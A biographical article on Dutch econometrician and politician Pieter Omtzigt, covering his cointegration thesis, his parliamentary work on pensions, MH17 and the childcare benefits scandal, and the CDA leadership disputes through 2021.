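# Pieter Omtzigt: econometrician, Dutch member of parliament and founder of New Social Contract

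## Training in economics and statistics, 1992 to 2003

Pieter Omtzigt (born in The Hague on 8 January 1974) is a Dutch econometrician and politician. He sat in the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch House of Representatives, from 2003 to 2025, with a break of a few months in 2010. He first represented the Christian Democratic Appeal (CDA), then sat as an independent, and finally led New Social Contract (NSC), which he founded in August 2023 and which won 20 of the 150 seats that November. He was a member for 7,381 days, according to the House's *Pieter Omtzigt* page. Before entering politics, he spent eleven years in economics and statistics, mostly in Italy. He finished his doctorate after he had entered parliament.

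### Seats, lists and cabinets

Dutch voters choose the 150 members from party lists by proportional representation, and votes from all the electoral districts count toward one national total. The electoral quota, the number of votes needed for one seat, is that total divided by 150. DutchNews.nl put it at 69,551 for the 2023 election.

Most people vote for the first candidate on a list, but they may choose anyone on it. According to the House of Representatives' *Voting* page, a candidate who wins more than a quarter of the quota in personal votes takes a seat regardless of list position, provided the party has won enough seats. At the 2023 quota that meant 17,388 votes. An act published in the official gazette, the Staatsblad (1997), lowered the threshold from half the quota. A politician with a personal following can therefore win a seat from a list position that the party expected to be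 too low.

A seat belongs to the member, so a member who leaves a party can stay on as an independent. Article 67 of the constitution lets members vote without binding instructions. In a Tweede Kamer debate of the 2016–17 session, a speaker quoted the minister Ronald Plasterk as saying that the Elections Act assigns seats to individual candidates, not to the groups that nominate them.

The House of Representatives' *Tasks of the informateur* page notes that no party has ever won more than half the vote, so a cabinet formation follows every election. According to the House's *The formation process*, the leaders of the political groups appoint a "scout", who consults all the parties. Within a week of the election, the new House debates the result and can then name one or more informateurs to find out which parties are ready to govern together. Once those parties have agreed, a formateur picks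 the ministers.

### Exeter, Florence, Varese, Amsterdam

Omtzigt left school in Hengelo, in the eastern Netherlands, in 1992. He completed a BA in Economics and Statistics with European Studies at the University of Exeter in 1996, after spending 1994–95 in Rome as an exchange student. The same year he became a doctoral researcher at the European University Institute in Florence. The House of Representatives also lists posts at the University of Insubria in Varese (2000 to 2002) and in econometrics at the University of Amsterdam (2002 to 2004), so he was working elsewhere for much of the time he was writing his doctoral thesis.

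His supervisor was Søren Johansen of the University of Copenhagen, whose methods are the standard ones for the problem studied in the thesis. Omtzigt defended the thesis on 13 December 2003, six months after he entered parliament, according to the institute's catalogue entry for Omtzigt (2003). Some profiles wrongly give another year for the doctorate or describe the Exeter degree as one in econometrics.

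### Cointegration

Many economic series, such as prices, incomes and the amount of money in circulation, drift without returning to a fixed level. The simplest model of such a series is a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a new shock. The shocks accumulate, so the longer the series runs, the further it may drift from its starting point. Ordinary regression is unreliable for such series, because two unrelated series that both drift can look closely connected.

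Sometimes, though, series drift together. They are cointegrated if a weighted combination of them stays stable while each one wanders. Johansen (2014), in *Times Series*, gave the example of American interest rates between 1987 and 2006. The six-month and three-year rates each moved without settling, but the difference between them was much steadier.

The model that Omtzigt worked with describes how such a system moves from one quarter to the next:

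ΔX(t) = αβ′X(t−1) + ΓΔX(t−1) + μ + ε(t)

X(t) is the list of series in quarter t, such as money, income and an interest rate, and Δ is the change from the previous quarter. The weights in β define the long-run relation, so β′X(t−1) measures how far the system was from that relation last quarter. α contains the speeds of adjustment, which determine how strongly each series responds to that gap. Γ gives the effect of last quarter's changes, μ contains the constant and the trend, and ε(t) is the new shock.

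Suppose, for example, that money is 10% above its long-run relation to income, that income does not respond, and that money adjusts to close a fifth of the gap each quarter (an α of −0.2). Without new shocks, the gap shrinks from 10% to 8%, then 6.4%, then about 5.1%. If α were zero, money would not adjust to close the gap, and there would be no long-run relation.

When a system has more than one long-run relation, the data alone cannot separate them, because the data determine only the product αβ′ and any mixture of two stable relations is also stable. To distinguish a demand for money from, say, a link between income and interest rates, the economist has to impose restrictions on β, such as giving a variable no weight in one relation or giving two variables equal and opposite weights. Much of the thesis is about which restrictions to impose and how to test them.

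### The thesis

In *Essays on Cointegration Analysis*, Omtzigt (2003) explained that he had set out to do applied economics. He wrote the first version of the last chapter, on Dutch money demand, in 1998, and the other chapters grew out of practical problems he ran into with those data. The puzzle was that the stock of money in the Netherlands had grown much faster than income for twenty years, which on a monetarist view should eventually cause inflation.

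He had quarterly figures from 1979 to 1998, and some of them needed work. Money-market interest rates meant little to households, because banks had begun to offer savers more than the market rate, so he built his own series from the best savings rates at two providers. The official price index for national output jumped by more than 5% a quarter in the early 1980s and behaved normally elsewhere. The statistics office told him that it knew of the fault but not how to repair it, and he used consumer prices instead. (Official figures came up again in his political work, in a 2024 memorandum on budget forecasts.)

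#### Automating the search

Chapter 3 addresses the tedium, and the arbitrariness, of looking for restrictions by hand. An economist may test a great many combinations and publish one or two. Critics called the procedure an art, or alchemy, and Omtzigt conceded that even the researcher who did a study often could not repeat it. His program, which he named "datamine", works as follows:

1. The user supplies any combinations of variables that economic theory suggests might be stable, such as money minus income or an interest rate minus inflation.
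2. The program adds each variable on its own and builds every admissible restriction on a single relation. It leaves out duplicates, and restrictions too loose to test.
3. It tests each restriction separately, with the other relations left free, and discards those with a p-value below 1%.
4. It combines the survivors, first in pairs and then in larger sets up to the number of long-run relations, and tests each combination at 1%. It tries only combinations that tell the relations apart.
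5. From everything accepted so far it keeps the models that also pass at 5%. It ranks them by the number of restrictions they impose, and breaks ties in favour of the higher p-value.

The economist then chooses among the top five. Omtzigt proved that with unlimited data the procedure would always reject false restrictions, and would wrongly reject the true model with a probability of at most 3% plus 2% for each long-run relation.

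Real series are short, so he also ran the program on simulated data whose true structure he knew. He generated 500 data sets for each design, with five variables and two long-run relations. The roots in the table measure persistence, and the closer they are to 1, the more slowly the system returns to equilibrium.

| Design | True restrictions ranked first | True restrictions in top five |
|---|---|---|
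| Two lags, roots 0.6 and 0.2, 100 observations | 53.6% | 72.8% |
| The same, with one hint from theory | 65.0% | 74.6% |
| The same, no hint, 1,000 observations | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| Two lags, roots 0.8 and 0.2, 100 observations | 5.8% | 19.6% |
| Two lags, roots 0.8 and 0.6, 100 observations | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| One lag, root 0.6, 100 observations | 91.0% | 91.6% |
| One lag, root 0.8, 100 observations | 44.8% | 66.4% |

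The program's results depend heavily on how quickly the data adjust. The invented money gap above, which keeps four-fifths of its size each quarter, has a root of 0.8. With such data, the program put the right model first less than half the time, and when Omtzigt added a second lag with a root of only 0.2, it nearly always failed. He called this a complete breakdown. It is a problem because slow adjustment is common in macroeconomic data. Oddly, fitting a model with too few lags helped. When the true process had three lags, the program found the right restrictions in 27.4% of runs fitted with three lags and 37.8% of those fitted with two.

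He also tried it on British money-demand data that David Hendry and Jurgen Doornik had analysed by hand. It took a few minutes on a Pentium II to produce a similar model with one more restriction than theirs.

#### Tests that reject too much

Part of the problem was that the usual tests rely on approximations that hold only in long series. A test at the 5% level should reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time, but in the first design in the table, a direct test of the true restrictions rejected them 19.2% of the time.

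In chapter 4, Omtzigt and the Italian econometrician Stefano Fachin compared two kinds of remedy. A Bartlett correction divides the test statistic by a factor that makes its average match what the approximation assumes. A bootstrap generates hundreds of artificial data sets from the estimated model and checks how often they produce a statistic as large as the real one. The fast double bootstrap refines this by drawing one further data set from each artificial one and using these to correct the bootstrap's own error.

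In their main experiment, with five variables, one long-run relation and 100 observations, the uncorrected test rejected a true hypothesis 66.0% of the time. The Bartlett correction reduced this rate to 35.8%, the bootstrap to 32.0% and the better version of the fast double bootstrap to 26.2%, all still far above 5%. With 400 observations, the corrected tests came close to 5%, while the uncorrected test's rate was 11.0%.

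They stressed a finding about power, the ability of a test to reject a false hypothesis. Both remedies need estimates of the model's parameters, and the established practice was to estimate them with the hypothesis under test imposed. If that hypothesis is false, the supposed long-run relation drifts as the variables themselves do, nothing in the data responds to it, and the estimate of α shrinks towards zero. The Bartlett factor, which depends on how long shocks persist, then becomes very large, and dividing the test statistic by it makes the result look insignificant. The bootstrap fails for a related reason, because its artificial data come from a model in which the long-run relation has vanished. In the simulations, both methods barely distinguished a false hypothesis from a true one.

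They solved this by leaving β free when estimating. In the bootstrap, they tested whether β equalled its estimate from the real data, because that hypothesis is true in the artificial data. The corrected tests then rejected a coefficient of 1, when the true value was 0.5, between 76% and 92% of the time. The uncorrected test rejected it 99% of the time, but a high rate is expected from that test because it also rejects two true hypotheses in three.

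Omtzigt and Fachin said economists should use the uncorrected tests "in no circumstance" and considered the fast double bootstrap the best alternative. They cautioned that their findings might not apply more widely, because they had varied only a few of their design's more than 120 parameters. The chapter appeared in *Econometric Reviews* in 2006. Russell Davidson and James MacKinnon, who had invented the fast double bootstrap, cited the work in a later paper, according to the *Pieter Herman Omtzigt* page on RePEc, a database of economics research.

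#### Back to the Dutch data

Omtzigt combined these tools in the money-demand chapter, with only partial success. He tested 37 hypotheses about a single long-run relation. The conventional bootstrap accepted all 37, which supports the point about power. His own version accepted 25, and when he combined those in pairs, 145 of 228 possible pairs passed, many of them incompatible with one another. He concluded that an automated search with bootstrapped tests was no use for these data and ran the search with uncorrected tests, which he and Fachin had told others to avoid.

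He also did not follow the ranking. The top models in the final search made no sense to him in light of economic theory, and he settled on a pair of relations that had ranked seventy-first in an earlier run. The program is designed to let the economist make the final choice, but only from a shortlist of five. The Dutch result therefore depends a good deal on his judgement as an economist, which the automation was meant to limit to a few visible decisions.

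Real money holdings moved one for one with real income, rose with the real interest rate on savings, and grew by a further 2.1% a year, which Omtzigt attributed to the gradual liberalisation of finance. They departed clearly from this relation only in 1986–87, when the banks had agreed with the central bank to limit credit. He found it remarkable that the relation had held through two decades of change in Dutch banking.

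Omtzigt derives a Bartlett correction for a wider class of models in one of the other chapters, and in another he and Paolo Paruolo work out the long-run effect of a one-time shock. The thesis came with a CD of programs so that readers could reproduce every result.

### Pensions and the CDA

Omtzigt began his doctoral research on pensions, under Ramon Marimon, and then switched to cointegration. He still did some work on pensions, and in 2001 he and Carolyn Dudek published a working paper at Insubria on globalisation and pension reform in Western Europe.

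Omtzigt's side interest in pensions led him into politics. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, he credited his pension research with putting him in touch with Dutch politics, and with the CDA in particular. He thanked four people for discussing the future of pensions with him: Marnix van Rij; Alex Krijger; Nicolien van Vroonhoven, who would succeed him as leader of NSC in 2025; and Jan-Peter Balkenende, by then prime minister. He did not explain how those conversations led to a place on the party's list. He remarked that it might be ironic that the research he had set aside was now part of his work, which by December 2003 was as a member of parliament. He later became the CDA's spokesman on pensions.

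## CDA member of parliament from 2003: pensions, MH17 and the childcare benefits scandal

Omtzigt was 51st on the CDA's list in the January 2003 election, and the party won 44 seats. He entered parliament that June, when a seat fell vacant. His place there remained insecure for almost a decade.

| Election | Place on CDA list | Personal votes | CDA seats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 51 | 1,010 | 44 | Entered in June through a vacancy |
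| 2006 | 37 | 1,934 | 41 | Elected |
| 2010 | 29 | 4,718 | 21 | Out in June, back in October through a vacancy |
| 2012 | 39 | 36,750 | 13 | Elected on preference votes |
| 2017 | 4 | 97,638 | 19 | Elected |

In 2012 the party put Omtzigt ten places lower than in 2010, and he could keep his seat only through personal votes. According to the Electoral Council's *Official results of the House of Representatives elections 12 September 2012* (2012), voters cast 9,424,235 valid votes. Dividing by the 150 seats gives a quota of just over 62,828, and a quarter of that is just over 15,707, so a candidate needed 15,708 personal votes. Omtzigt received more than twice as many, enough to keep his seat even under the pre-1997 threshold of about 31,400.

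At Omtzigt's farewell from parliament on 13 May 2025, the Speaker, Martin Bosma, wrongly dated this comeback to 2021 and credited it to 37,000 preference votes, as recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Afscheid van de leden Omtzigt en Van den Hil*. Omtzigt was second on the list in 2021, and 37,000 is the rounded figure from 2012.

### Pensions

Few members wanted the pensions portfolio. At a local CDA evening, Omtzigt recalled that people had thought him mad to ask for it, according to Veenstra's minutes, *Verslag pensioendiscussie met Pieter Omtzigt* (2016). He said he found pensions interesting partly because so much money was involved, by then some €1,200 to €1,300 billion. To explain the funds' difficulties, he gave the example of savings that would grow to €1,600 over forty years at 7% interest but would reach only about €150 at the rates of the time. When a businessman on the panel said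 that someone had taken €10 billion out of the civil servants' fund, Omtzigt disputed this account and offered to look up the figure.

He also campaigned for survivor's pensions, which some funds had reduced because they assumed that both partners now worked. The pensions trade magazine IPE (2005) reported his objection that nearly half of working women had part-time jobs, and that women earned less and lived longer than men. He thought the cuts could affect a million people.

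### The central bank's pay

In 2004, parliament was considering a bill to merge the central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, with the regulator of pension funds and insurers. Omtzigt and the CDA supported the merger. According to IPE, he discovered how much the bank's board members received by reading its annual report. The report started the affair, but a full breakdown by person came only after questions in parliament.

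Gerrit Zalm, the finance minister, promised that breakdown on 1 June, in time for the vote on the bill. Two days later he wrote that he could not meet the deadline (Minister van Financiën, 2004). He sent the figures in another letter on 8 June (Minister van Financiën, 2004). The director of supervision received a salary of €362,250, including €50,000 to compensate for lower pension rights. The bank had also paid €248,489 in pension premiums for him in 2002, which brings the total to about €610,000. The president, Nout Wellink, earned €390,900, or about €602,000 with his 2002 premiums. In 2003 the bank had also set aside €1.5 million for the board's early retirement, in most cases at 60.

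Omtzigt went through these sums in committee on 21 June. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2004) contains his main objections:

- The bank was urging older people to work longer while paying for its own board to stop early.
- It had put an extra €55 million into its staff pension fund in one year, which raised pension costs to more than 75% of wages and reduced the dividend to the state.
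- The pensions regulator had pressed other funds to economise, yet it charged those same funds for its own staff's pensions.
- After the merger, the bank would supervise its own pension fund.

Zalm admitted that he had misread a footnote in the annual report and misinformed the House. He defended part of the arrangement, though. The bank had replaced a pay-as-you-go early-retirement scheme with one that needed capital up front, so the €1.5 million payment did not mean that the board's pensions had risen by that amount. But the new scheme let board members who kept working convert unused early-retirement rights into a larger pension later. Zalm had agreed with the bank to block that.

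The CDA then forced another round of debate. IPE reported that parliament had delayed the merger. When the House met on 1 September, Stef Blok, the spokesman for the liberal VVD, said that the matter was finished and that members should vote. Omtzigt, Van Egerschot and Heemskerk (2004) proposed in *Amendement van het lid Omtzigt c.s* that the minister should have to approve the board's pensions and expenses as well as its salaries.

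Wellink had replied over the summer in a letter to the financial newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* and in an open letter. He called Omtzigt's comments "tendentious and grievous", according to IPE. In the September debate (Tweede Kamer, 2004), the Labour member Heemskerk complained that a bank president had gone to the press about an MP's research. Zalm thought Wellink was within his rights as a citizen. He promised an independent study of the board's pay, but refused Omtzigt's request to warn the House before approving any further payment into the pension fund. He said he would report such a decision after taking it, and the House could dismiss him if it disagreed.

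In July 2005, the Minister van Financiën (2005) reported that the consultants had found the president's salary to be within a reasonable range and the directors' salaries slightly above it. Zalm and the bank's supervisory board did not cut anyone's salary, but they extended an existing freeze to 2008. They reduced the president's expense allowance from €12,000 to €7,200 and raised the pension age for new board members from 62 to 65. They also reversed the early-retirement conversion and returned the money this released to the bank. In an earlier letter, the Minister van Financiën (2005) had set out how to separate the pension funds from the bank, another of Omtzigt's requests.

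### MH17

Omtzigt was just as persistent about Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile brought down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people, 196 of them Dutch. In the written questions *Vragen van het lid Omtzigt (CDA)* (2017), which Blok answered as a minister, Omtzigt reminded the cabinet of what it had written about article 68 of the constitution, which gives parliament its right to information. Prime minister Mark Rutte accused him of insinuations "below the belt".

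In May 2017 Omtzigt sat on the panel at a meeting that relatives of MH17 victims attended. A Ukrainian man, Aleksandr R., said he had seen other aircraft near the airliner and asked whom he should approach. Omtzigt told him to go to the Joint Investigation Team, the international criminal inquiry.

That November, the newspaper NRC revealed that the two had met beforehand. According to DutchNews.nl's *Omtzigt faces calls to quit over ‘fake witness’* (2017), the evidence consisted of a recording of the private meeting and text messages in which Omtzigt advised the man's interpreter how to phrase the question. The man had not been at home on the night of the crash, and officials had already interviewed him and discounted him as a witness. His story also matched a theory that Russia had repeatedly promoted to dispute the finding that a Buk missile from separatist-held territory had hit the plane.

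Omtzigt responded on Twitter, "In my determination to get answers on this subject I behaved inappropriately." The Dutch word he used, *onzorgvuldig*, is closer to "carelessly". Frans Weisglas, a former Speaker from the VVD, said the allegations, if proven, justified Omtzigt's departure from parliament, and the chair of the relatives' foundation wanted him held responsible. Hella Hueck, who had chaired the meeting, said in his defence that he had helped her and the organisers prevent a half-hour tirade. She said he had not arranged speaking time for the man, because anyone could speak.

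Her defence answers the charge that he smuggled the man onto the programme, but not why he coached the man's question and then answered it from the panel as though hearing it for the first time. DutchNews.nl reported no evidence that he knew the story was false, but he had given a platform to a witness whom investigators had already ruled out.

He gave up his role as the party's MH17 spokesman on 13 November but kept his seat. The party accepted his explanation the next day, according to DutchNews.nl's *CDA MP does not have to resign* (2017), which noted that the governing coalition had a majority of one. A day later, DutchNews.nl's *MH17 investigation ‘could be hurt’ by Omtzigt’s fake witness* (2017) reported a warning that the misinformation could damage the investigation.

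### Council of Europe

Omtzigt also joined the Dutch delegation to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, the human-rights organisation in Strasbourg, in 2004. The Assembly appoints some members as rapporteurs, who investigate a subject and draft a resolution for the others to vote on. Omtzigt became rapporteur on mass surveillance in 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about the American intelligence services, and the Assembly concluded in 2015 that the practices Snowden had revealed endangered human rights. In 2018 he became rapporteur on the murder of Daphne Caruana Galizia, a Maltese journalist who had investigated corruption and was killed by a car bomb in October 2017. On the basis of his report, the Assembly called on Malta in 2019 to open an independent public inquiry, and Malta did so later that year. Omtzigt also wrote reports on the protection of whistleblowers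 and became the Assembly's general rapporteur on that subject in 2021.

### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare, with a larger share for parents on lower incomes. The tax authority paid it in monthly advances, based on parents' own estimates of their income and hours, and settled the account after the year ended. Many parents therefore had to repay something in an ordinary year. The scandal arose from how the authority treated incomplete payments and paperwork.

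Suppose a family's childcare cost €12,000 a year, of which the benefit covered €10,000 and the parents owed €2,000. If the parents could prove payment of only €1,500 of their share, the authority demanded the whole €10,000 back instead of reducing the benefit in proportion. It held that parents who could not show that they had paid the full cost had no right to any benefit. Over several years such claims could reach tens of thousands of euros. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. The authority also refused ordinary repayment plans to parents whom it accused of intent or gross negligence.

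#### The risk-classification model

From 2013 the tax authority used a risk-classification model to decide which applications its staff should check by hand. The model was trained on earlier applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect, and it gave each new application a risk score. Staff then checked those with the highest scores, without knowing why the model had picked them.

One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in July 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, because the tax authority did not need that information to select applications for checks. It also found that fraud investigators had used nationality in their searches, and that in 2018 the tax authority still held data on the second nationality of 1.4 million Dutch citizens, which it should have deleted years earlier. It later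 imposed a fine of €2.75 million.

Families could also come under suspicion without the model. CAF 11, the case that first drew attention to the affair, began when a fraud team investigated a childminding agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of the agency's customers as a group. However a family came under suspicion, the all-or-nothing rule determined the size of its debt.

In his farewell letter of 13 May 2025, which Bosma read to the House, Omtzigt criticised "impossible, complex bureaucratic systems" that "we ourselves no longer understand". He wrote that no member could explain exactly how income tax and the benefits worked, or how to calculate a disability payment. He did not mention algorithms or AI, and his complaint about the rules would apply equally to a system run entirely on paper.

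#### From the first questions to the cabinet's resignation

The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in the Eindhoven case in August 2017. Omtzigt raised the case in parliament, where Renske Leijten of the opposition Socialist Party became his closest ally. They wanted to know who had stopped the payments and on what evidence, and pressed for the parents' files and compensation. Omtzigt's party was in the governing coalition, as it had been during the central bank affair, so he was pursuing a cabinet he was supposed to support. In his farewell speech, Bosma recalled Omtzigt at the microphone demanding a statement of facts, preferably with a timeline and by noon the day before.

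The answers came slowly, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws obtained many of the documents first. In December 2019 parents received files with page after page blacked out, and Menno Snel, the state secretary responsible, resigned that month. In the autumn of 2020 a memo from March 2017 came to light. In it Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, had told her superiors that the authority had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Parliament had spent three years asking about a case in which the authority's own lawyer had already found for the parents. (Further records stayed out of public view until 2026.)

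A parliamentary committee questioned officials and ministers under oath in November 2020. In its report of 17 December, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the committee concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed the tax authority, successive cabinets and the courts, and it blamed parliament itself for passing legislation that left too little room for individual circumstances. On 15 January 2021, two months before an election, Rutte's cabinet resigned over the affair and stayed on as a caretaker government.

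### The dispute over his earlier role

If parliament shared the blame, Omtzigt perhaps did too, since he had been a member for most of the system's existence. In the opinion piece *De grillige Pieter Omtzigt had goud in handen*, the veteran political journalist Vrijsen (2025) accused him of defending, on the CDA's behalf, the bills that created the benefits system. Vrijsen also accused him of being among those who demanded a very tough approach to fraud about ten years later, after the discovery that people in Bulgaria were living off Dutch benefits.

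Some evidence from the time makes the first accusation plausible. According to IPE, his portfolio in early 2005 included health care, and the new system included a health-care benefit. Vrijsen traces the system to a CDA belief in personal responsibility, with the state as a last resort. Omtzigt used similar terms that year when he praised a new savings scheme for leave and early retirement, telling IPE that it was "much more down to the individual's own responsibility" and let the government concentrate on people who really needed help. But the interview does not show what he said about childcare, or whether he foresaw what the repayment rules would do.

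The second accusation is harder to assess, since Vrijsen quotes nothing from the fraud debates and gives no dates for them. He also accepts Omtzigt's claim to have constantly warned against excessive fraud control, adding only that the warnings came in debates that nobody noticed. A politician can consistently demand action against organised fraud and warn against punishing innocent people, so on Vrijsen's own account the criticism is partly about which message the public remembered. It would be more serious if Omtzigt had supported the specific measures that ruined families, but Vrijsen's column does not establish that he did.

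In his farewell letter, Omtzigt included himself among those responsible, writing that "we" had invented the systems. He also wrote that the scandal had become a turning point in his work only after more than thirteen years in the House.

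## Leaving the CDA and founding New Social Contract, 2020 to 2023

The benefits scandal made Omtzigt famous at a time when the CDA had no leader. Sybrand Buma had left national politics in May 2019 to become mayor of Leeuwarden, and Pieter Heerma, who took over the parliamentary group, did not want to lead the party into the 2021 election. That left two ministers, Hugo de Jonge (health) and Wopke Hoekstra (finance). The party's council hoped that the chairman, Rutger Ploum, could settle the matter with them in private. According to the CDA's review of the election, *Zij aan zij werken aan herstel!* (2021), it was clear by mid-June 2020 that he could not. The party called a members' vote that would open three weeks later, and Hoekstra announced that he would not stand.

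Omtzigt (2021) recalled in *Schriftelijke reactie Pieter Omtzigt voor de commissie Spies*, his later memo to the reviewers, that he had expected the board to simply appoint Hoekstra. He entered just before the deadline. When his candidacy became known, De Jonge's had been public for ten days, and Omtzigt had less than two weeks to campaign.

### A contested vote

The pandemic ruled out a congress and there was no time for a postal ballot, so members voted online or by telephone. Voting opened on the evening of 6 July and stopped the next day because an ethical hacker had broken into the system to expose its weaknesses. According to Omtzigt, the hacker had cast three votes, one for each candidate. The party scrapped the votes and began again on 9 July, asking members for a postcode and membership number as well as their seven-digit code. It also brought in a notary, as Omtzigt's team had requested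 from the start.

De Jonge won 48.7% in the first round, Omtzigt 39.7% and Mona Keijzer, a junior minister, 11.6%. Keijzer then backed Omtzigt. His share rose by 9.6 points in the run-off and De Jonge's by 2, but De Jonge still won by 50.7% to 49.3%.

During the run-off, six members reported that they had voted for one candidate and received a message thanking them for supporting the other. Three more came forward in August. In his memo, Omtzigt gave several reasons for distrusting the party's handling of the complaints:

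- One person had built the voting system, could change its code and read out the result. The same person investigated the complaints.
- That investigation traced how the complainants had voted, so the ballot could not have been anonymous.
- A staff member on the party's telephone team had noted four such cases herself, in a log that the party no longer had. The team had four to six people, and he doubted that the true total was six.
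- The party had blocked internet addresses abroad without telling members. There were complaints from the border regions, where his support was strongest, and many northern members had already left on holiday.

The review committee, led by former minister Liesbeth Spies, agreed that too much had depended on one person and that the party had not tested or secured the system properly. It did not accept that the result was wrong. Using the log files, the notary had found that a vote for a candidate produced a confirmation for that same candidate. An outside firm, CGI, found no gross irregularities that could have affected the outcome. Both candidates said in August 2020 that they could respect the result.

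The remaining dispute is over what CGI could check. Omtzigt quoted its finding that it could not observe how the log had been filtered and exported, because the party had deleted the voting environment straight after the run-off. The Spies committee replied that the logs and the database were safe on a disk held by the notary. Both statements can be true, because the records survived the deletion of the software that produced them. The winner would have changed only if about one ballot in 140 had gone to the wrong candidate. Nobody has produced evidence of errors on that scale, but the party lost the best means of ruling them out when it deleted the system.

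### Hoekstra takes over

Before the announcement on 15 July, De Jonge asked Omtzigt to be his "running mate", a term with no fixed meaning in Dutch politics. Omtzigt wrote that they agreed it meant he would help negotiate the next government and have a say in the list of candidates. He also wrote that Ploum separately agreed that Omtzigt would take over if De Jonge dropped out. Omtzigt's campaign manager had advised him not to accept the result until the party explained the irregularities, but Omtzigt overruled him because he did not want to keep the cameras waiting for hours.

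De Jonge withdrew on 10 December 2020. The CDA review mentions the second wave of the pandemic, which needed his full attention as minister, but also falling polls, disappointing donations and members who had never accepted him. On 11 December the board consulted party council members one by one and found unanimous support for Hoekstra. Omtzigt backed the nomination, and the party stopped using the term "running mate".

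The Spies committee could not establish whether Ploum had made the promise, because the accounts contradicted each other. It added that a chairman had no authority to make one. Omtzigt therefore had no formal claim to the leadership, but he still had reason to feel aggrieved, because nearly half the voting members had wanted him as leader five months earlier and the post went to a man who had declined to stand for their vote. Members surveyed by the committee also had questions about the procedure.

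### The photographed note

In the election of 17 March 2021, the CDA fell from 19 seats to 15. Omtzigt, second on the list, won 342,472 preference votes, three and a half times his 2017 total. He had stepped back in February, and the review listed his absence among the reasons the campaign looked divided. Members found it hard to understand why he then presented a book.

The two scouts who opened the cabinet formation were Annemarie Jorritsma of the VVD and Kajsa Ollongren of the social-liberal D66. On the morning of 25 March, Ollongren learned that she had tested positive for the coronavirus and hurried out with her papers under her arm. A press photographer took a picture in which her notes for the next round of talks were legible when enlarged. *Evaluatie kabinetsformatie 2021/22* (Van Baalen, van Kessel and colleagues, 2023), the official evaluation of the formation, lists the legible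 phrases, including "stability CDA group", "negotiating style Hoekstra" and "positie Omtzigt, functie elders" (position Omtzigt, a post elsewhere). It looked as though politicians had been discussing how to get a troublesome member out of the House by promoting him to another post. Both scouts resigned that day.

Late that evening Rutte said on television that he had not talked about Omtzigt with the scouts, and that Sigrid Kaag, the leader of D66, had told him she had not either. The scouts then changed their explanation twice in four days. They first attributed the phrase partly to media reports, though van Baalen and colleagues point out that no outlet had mentioned another post for Omtzigt between election day and the photograph. On 29 March they withdrew that explanation, took sole responsibility for the note, and wrote that none of the party leaders had spoken to them about Omtzigt.

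This was also untrue. Geert Wilders, the leader of the Party for Freedom (PVV), insisted on seeing all the documents, and they came out on 1 April. The officials' record of the conversation with Rutte on 22 March included the line "Je moet wat met Omtzigt, minister maken" ("You have to do something with Omtzigt, make him a minister"). Other notes suggested that Jorritsma had mentioned making him Speaker. She told the House that she could not have meant it seriously.

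### The debate of 1 April

In his opening speech, Wilders called Rutte a liar and tabled a motion of no confidence. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Ontstane situatie in de verkennende fase van de kabinetsformatie*, Rutte replied that he had answered the press in good conscience but had misremembered the conversation. He kept to this through three hours of interruptions. By way of explanation, he said that Hoekstra had told him during the campaign that Omtzigt might become a minister, and that shortly after the election he had told Hoekstra the VVD would not object. He said the idea had been in his head, but he did not remember repeating it to the scouts. Hoekstra confirmed that they had talked. Lilian Marijnissen of the Socialist Party was unconvinced, noting that Omtzigt's name was the first item in the record of what Rutte had said about the election result.

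Rutte also argued that "a post elsewhere" could hardly refer to the cabinet. This was a weak defence, because a Dutch minister cannot keep a seat in the House, so becoming one would also have removed Omtzigt from parliament. However, Omtzigt's own party leader had publicly suggested the same promotion, so the idea was not in itself a plot. The documents prove that Rutte's denial was false, but not that he knew it was.

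Kaag and Hoekstra (2021), in *Motie van de leden Kaag en Hoekstra*, disapproved of Rutte's conduct, stated that he "did not speak the truth" in the media, and called the note extremely harmful because it suggested that someone wanted to sideline a critical member. Every party except the VVD voted for this motion. The motion of no confidence failed because only the opposition supported it, and Rutte stayed on. The formation lasted almost ten months, a record.

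Omtzigt was on leave and missed the debate. DutchNews.nl reported that a Maurice de Hond poll from the weekend before had suggested Omtzigt could win 23 seats with his own party, more than D66 or the PVV.

### The memo

In the spring, Omtzigt wrote his memo for the Spies committee. The newspaper *De Limburger* obtained it, and its contents became public on 10 June. He wrote that he had felt undervalued and at times unsafe in the party while pursuing the benefits scandal. DutchNews.nl's *CDA MP ‘puts bomb under party’ with 76-page list of damaging claims* (2021) reported that the memo included internal messages and that, according to Omtzigt, people in the party had called him a psychopath, a sick man and a moron.

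His most serious charge was that three sponsors, who had together given the campaign about €1 million, and someone on the campaign team had an interest in changing the party's plans. He had not found the three in the official register of donors. He added, though the press account omits this, that if they had given shortly before the election, they could appear in the list due the following year. Their absence from the register therefore did not prove a breach. As evidence of influence, he pointed to Hoekstra's "New Deal", a late campaign document. He wrote that its only list of concrete measures consisted of things that sponsors from small and medium-sized businesses wanted, such as changes to inheritance tax. Such a match is a reason to ask questions, but parties also attract donors who already agree with them.

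Marnix van Rij, the interim chairman, "categorically" denied that wealthy sponsors had influenced the manifesto. Hoekstra called the memo "extremely annoying and damaging" and wanted to discuss it internally first.

In much of the memo, though, Omtzigt criticised the CDA for running out of ideas. He complained that it had entered the 2017 coalition talks with national service as a flagship policy but no detailed plan for it, and that it had described the housing shortage in its 2017 manifesto without producing a plan to build the houses. He feared that lobbyists would help write the programme.

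The CDA published the committee's findings in July, after he had left the party. They cover events only up to 18 March 2021, so they leave out the photographed note and the leak. The committee described a hostile atmosphere, rival camps and manners unworthy of the party, which broadly fits his account. It had promised its witnesses confidentiality and attributed no remarks to anyone. It also criticised a minority for not accepting the majority's choice of leader, and said that "no one is bigger than the party". It concluded that the CDA was to blame for its own election defeat, and advised the party to avoid leadership contests and put forward a single candidate.

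### Departure and return

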